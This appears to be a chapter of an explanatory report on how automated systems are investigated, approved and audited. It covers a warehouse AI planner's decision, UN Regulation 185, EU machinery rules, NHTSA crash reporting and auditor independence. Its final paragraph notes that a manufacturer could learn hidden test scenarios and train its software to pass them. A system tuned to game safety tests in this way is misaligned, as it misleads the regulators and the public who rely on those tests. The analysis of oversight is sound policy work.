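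Investigators still can't tell from the record why the planner chose that spot when the sign was in view. It may have failed to detect the sign, or detected it but given more weight to the full storage lanes. Longer written reasoning might not settle this, since an agent can discuss an obstacle and then act as if it weren't there. A more structured format would help. Jindal and colleagues trained their model to list every object in the image and mark whether each one met the stated limit before answering. An investigator could check such a list against the photograph to see whether it included the sign. A VLA working alone would produce no plan line unless its makers had trained it to write one.

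The investigator can also give the same planner the saved image and instruction 100 times, then repeat the test with the exit sign edited out. If the planner chooses door C about equally often in both tests, the sign probably had little influence. If it chooses door C in 5 runs with the sign and 90 without, the sign usually keeps it from choosing that door, and the accident was one of the exceptions. Neither result shows what happened inside the model on the day, but they point to different remedies. The test requires a saved copy of planner 5.1. If a warehouse rents its planner from a cloud service, the supplier may already have replaced that version, so the contract should require the supplier to keep old versions available for investigations.

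## Who checks the evidence and the records?

An investigator who wants to know why the pallet ended up at the fire exit may depend on companies with a stake in the answer. Even before any accident, most of the evidence that a machine is safe comes from the firm selling it. How much of that evidence an outsider examines depends on the machine and the country.

### Three routes to market

| | UN vehicle rules | EU machinery, strictest category | US vehicles |
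|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks before sale | An approval authority, or a testing company it appoints | An independent "notified body" | The manufacturer |
| What the checker sees | The safety case, the management system and test results | The technical file and usually a sample machine | The manufacturer's own evidence, which it need not submit for approval |
| What follows the sale | Monitoring and reports by the manufacturer | Checks by national authorities | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |

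Under UN Regulation No. 185, the outside check comes first. Countries that apply the Regulation recognise each other's approvals, so one authority's decision can open many markets. At a January 2026 meeting, Switzerland asked whether the Regulation's competence requirements also bind authorities that only accept another country's approval. The UK replied that they bind only the authority that grants it, UNECE reports. Countries therefore don't each need to hire their own experts in automated driving, but a manufacturer could look for the least demanding authority.

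The EU's Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for only a few kinds of product. Suppose the maker of our pallet robot develops a person detector that keeps learning in the warehouse, and relies on it to stop the robot. An outside assessor, called a notified body, would have to assess that detector. If the robot relied on a scanner and a simple program instead, the maker could normally do the assessment without a notified body.

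The European Union puts a type of machine in the strictest category only if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition. One such condition is that methods for assessing a new technology's risks are still uncertain, which fits learned components well. Another is that similar serious accidents keep happening. EU countries must send the European Commission accident data, including serious "close calls", every five years, and a country with concerns can prompt an assessment sooner. This process will work poorly for warehouse robots until someone collects better accident data.

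In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the certificate doesn't cover how well the software drives.

Requiring approval before sale keeps dangerous cars off the road, but it also delays safe ones. If Waymo's comparison with human drivers is right, its cars avoid about three injury crashes per million miles. A six-month delay to a fleet that would have driven 100 million miles in that time would then mean roughly 300 more injury crashes. A regulator can't know in advance which kind of car it is delaying, so the case for prior approval is strongest when a system is new and has little safety record.

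### Auditing the organisation

Regulation No. 185 requires an audit of the manufacturer as well as a review of its car. The audit examines the manufacturer's safety management system, the rules and responsibilities by which it finds hazards, decides what to do about them and learns from accidents. According to Sidley, the January draft of the parallel Global Technical Regulation called for periodic independent audits, both internal and external, throughout the system's life.

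If a test driver reports that a car was slow to recognise someone carrying an umbrella, an auditor can follow that report through the company, checking who received it, whether engineers looked for similar cases, and who had the power to delay the next software release. The auditor might find that the report sat unread for two months, which a track test would not reveal.

This kind of audit could have helped before the Tempe crash. The NTSB criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of test drivers, which are both management responsibilities.

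Under draft guidance on the UN rules, the authority, or the testing company acting for it, has to verify that a manufacturer's safety policy states the company's principles and objectives, recognises the risks of automated driving and describes who is responsible for safety. The policy must also contain evidence of commitment and explain how the company involves its staff in a culture of safety.

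A company could write all of this down and still ignore its engineers' warnings. Some proposed edits to the guidance increase this risk. The earlier text called for "effective communication channels", while the proposed wording, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, focuses on whether channels exist. Another edit replaces the expectation that a company actively develop its staff's competence with a check that training plans exist and are maintained. The drafters wanted to streamline the text, and existence is certainly easier to check. But a checklist that covered only whether Cruise could communicate with regulators would have missed the problem there, since many employees knew about the dragging and none mentioned it aloud to officials.

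An auditor can test how well a company handles hazard reports by sampling them. Suppose a company has 1,000 reports on file and mishandled 20 of them. If the auditor picks 50 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 is about 64%. Checking 150 raises the chance to about 96% but takes three times the work. If the company picks the 50, the auditor may find none of the mishandled reports.

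### What manufacturers report after approval

An approval rests partly on predictions, so the UN rules also require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences" to the authorities. They must also investigate these events and update their list of hazards with the results. If a car misjudges a temporary traffic light, for example, the manufacturer should look for the same weakness elsewhere and revise the safety case.

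The value of these reports depends on which driving events regulators count as reportable. The draft guidance includes report templates and thresholds for critical occurrences, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A threshold based on injuries would give authorities a short list of serious events, but mostly when it was too late to prevent them. Authorities would get earlier warnings from a threshold based on hard braking, but the important reports could be hard to find among thousands of harmless ones.

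Some details are still under discussion. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in October 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments on management systems and in-service reporting, and the UK asked what manufacturers should report after a car has completed its fallback.

Fast reporting matters because every car in a fleet may share the same fault. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 12 hours a day drives 60,000 hours in five days and 360,000 in a month. If a manufacturer waits a month to report a software fault, the public is exposed to it for six times as long as with a five-day deadline, unless the manufacturer fixes it before then.

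### Crash reports in the United States

American regulators have no approval stage for automated driving systems, so they rely heavily on crash reports. Since 2021, NHTSA has required named companies, under its Standing General Order, to report crashes involving driverless systems or "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A crash on a public road counts if the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

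The current deadlines appear in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026).

| Crash | Driverless system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag fires, or the crash involves a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A tow truck removes a vehicle | 5 days | No report |
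| Property damage only: likely to exceed $1,000, or the car hit something or crashed alone | 15th of the next month | No report |

The reporting deadline is counted from when the company hears of the crash, even if the only source is a news story or an unproven claim, so the company can't wait for its own investigation to end. The order also covers some crashes in which the automated car touched nothing. If a robotaxi brakes without reason and the van behind swerves into a lamp post, the operator has to report the crash when someone alleges that the braking contributed.

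NHTSA amended the order in April 2025, and the changes took effect on 16 June. The amendment introduced the $1,000 threshold for minor crashes, stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they had different information, and ended monthly filings from companies with nothing to report. Companies no longer have to report many minor collisions in which another vehicle hit a stationary robotaxi.

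In its 2026 proposal, NHTSA applied to renew its approval to collect information under the order, and the "modifications" it listed were ones it had already made in 2025. Federal agencies need permission from the Office of Management and Budget to collect information from the public, and NHTSA's last three-year approval dated from March 2023. The agency received 14 comments, four of them from the same person. Most supported the renewal but wanted changes, and NHTSA kept the order as it was. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory incident reporting essential to the agency's safety work.

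NHTSA rejected adding near misses because of the extra work for companies. The agency's own estimates in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) help to test that argument. It estimates two hours per report and about 19,200 hours a year for the whole industry. With 106 companies on the list, that averages about 180 hours each, or roughly a month of one person's time.

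NHTSA's estimate looks high because it assumes 5,425 driverless crashes a year. The agency received reports of only 517 between mid-June and the end of 2025, or about 950 a year. If companies also had to report ten near misses for every crash, they would spend about 19,000 more hours a year, roughly doubling NHTSA's estimate. A short automatic summary of each near miss could reduce that time considerably.

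From June 2025 to July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up with companies on the existing reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The agency plans to turn the order into a regulation, which would be harder to withdraw.

### Why the counts can't rank companies

NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and says it isn't designed to produce normalised data, meaning data adjusted for differences such as how far each fleet drives. For example, if company A reported 40 crashes over 20 million miles and company B reported 10 over 2 million, A would have four times as many reports but a lower crash rate (2 per million miles, compared with 5 for B).

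Companies also differ in how much they know about their cars' crashes. A robotaxi operator may learn of a collision within seconds from the car's own data, while a carmaker whose vehicles send no data may hear of one only if the owner complains. Ranking companies by raw counts would therefore make the ones that monitor their cars best look less safe. Comparing years is also risky, because the June 2025 changes removed many minor crashes from the count, so a lower count may not mean that cars became safer.

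NHTSA could remove the largest obstacle by requiring each operator to report its monthly mileage by city. Operators of driverless fleets already have these figures, so this would take little work. If operators object that competitors could work out their plans from the figures, NHTSA could publish them a few months late. Researchers would still have to adjust for differences in roads, weather and time of day.

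### Audits of AI developers

Audits are also spreading to companies that develop AI models. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. The White House accord of September 2026 also includes outside auditing, but the accord is voluntary.

These measures cover a developer's practices, much as an audit of a carmaker's safety management system does. An auditor might check whether the developer tests its models for dangerous abilities before release and investigates incidents afterwards. This matters because one careless developer can affect thousands of customers.

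An audit of the developer reveals little about the agent that dispatches our warehouse's robots, because the agent's safety also depends on the warehouse's own choices, such as which robots the agent may command and which jobs need a clerk's approval. If someone accidentally gives the agent permission to raise speed limits, that audit won't show the mistake. The UN rules deal with a similar gap by pairing the audit of the company with a safety case for the particular driving system. A warehouse could do the same on a smaller scale by having someone outside the project test the agent's permissions and compare a sample of the agent's traces with the robots' logs.

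### What weakens an audit

An auditor who depends on the company for data can examine only what the company hands over. Random sampling helps if the company's files are complete, but not if someone left out the worst reports. To find omissions, the auditor needs records from elsewhere, such as police reports, insurance claims or complaints from the public. Matching these records with the company's files takes time and raises privacy problems, because the records may name injured people.

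The evidence may also be split between companies. The UK and its vehicle approval agency have explored approving an automated driving system separately from the car. A supplier could then go through one independent audit and sell its system to several carmakers. According to their paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, companies might withhold information and legal responsibility could become unclear. For example, a carmaker that moves a camera by 20 centimetres might not know that the supplier had tested only the old position. The paper suggests shared management requirements and tests in the finished vehicle, which would lose some of the savings from a single audit.

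A company that chooses and pays its auditor creates a subtler problem, because an auditor who finds serious faults may lose next year's contract. A register like California's could make it easier to check who the auditors are, but it wouldn't by itself change who pays them. A stronger remedy would be for the authority to assign auditors and pay them from an industry levy. However, a new auditor needs time to understand a complex system, and there may be few qualified people without ties to the industry. A cheaper option is to have a second auditor repeat one audit in ten, chosen at random. That would add about a tenth to the total cost, and no auditor would know in advance which reports a second auditor would check.

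Independence also matters for the people who interpret the rules. A new UN workshop on putting Regulation No. 185 into practice first met on 15 October 2026. Its chairs come from the governments of Canada, France and Japan, but its secretaries come from the TÜV Association, which represents testing companies, and OICA, which represents carmakers. Both organizations know the practical problems well, but they also have a financial interest in how demanding the audits become. Including accident investigators and road safety groups would help balance those interests.

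An audit can become outdated when the software changes. If a manufacturer releases a new version every month and each review takes six weeks, the authority falls further behind with every release. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how companies produce updates, including how they select training data, test new models and control changes. This is partly to avoid requiring a new approval for every model update.

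This would let a manufacturer correct a dangerous fault quickly, which is a strong argument for it. But a good process can still produce a bad update, and an auditor who examined only the process might not notice. Authorities could therefore let minor updates through and require a fresh check when a change affects how the car detects people or decides to brake. They could run that check with test scenarios the manufacturer has never seen. They would have to keep replacing the scenarios, because after a few rounds the manufacturer could work out what they contain and train its software to pass them.
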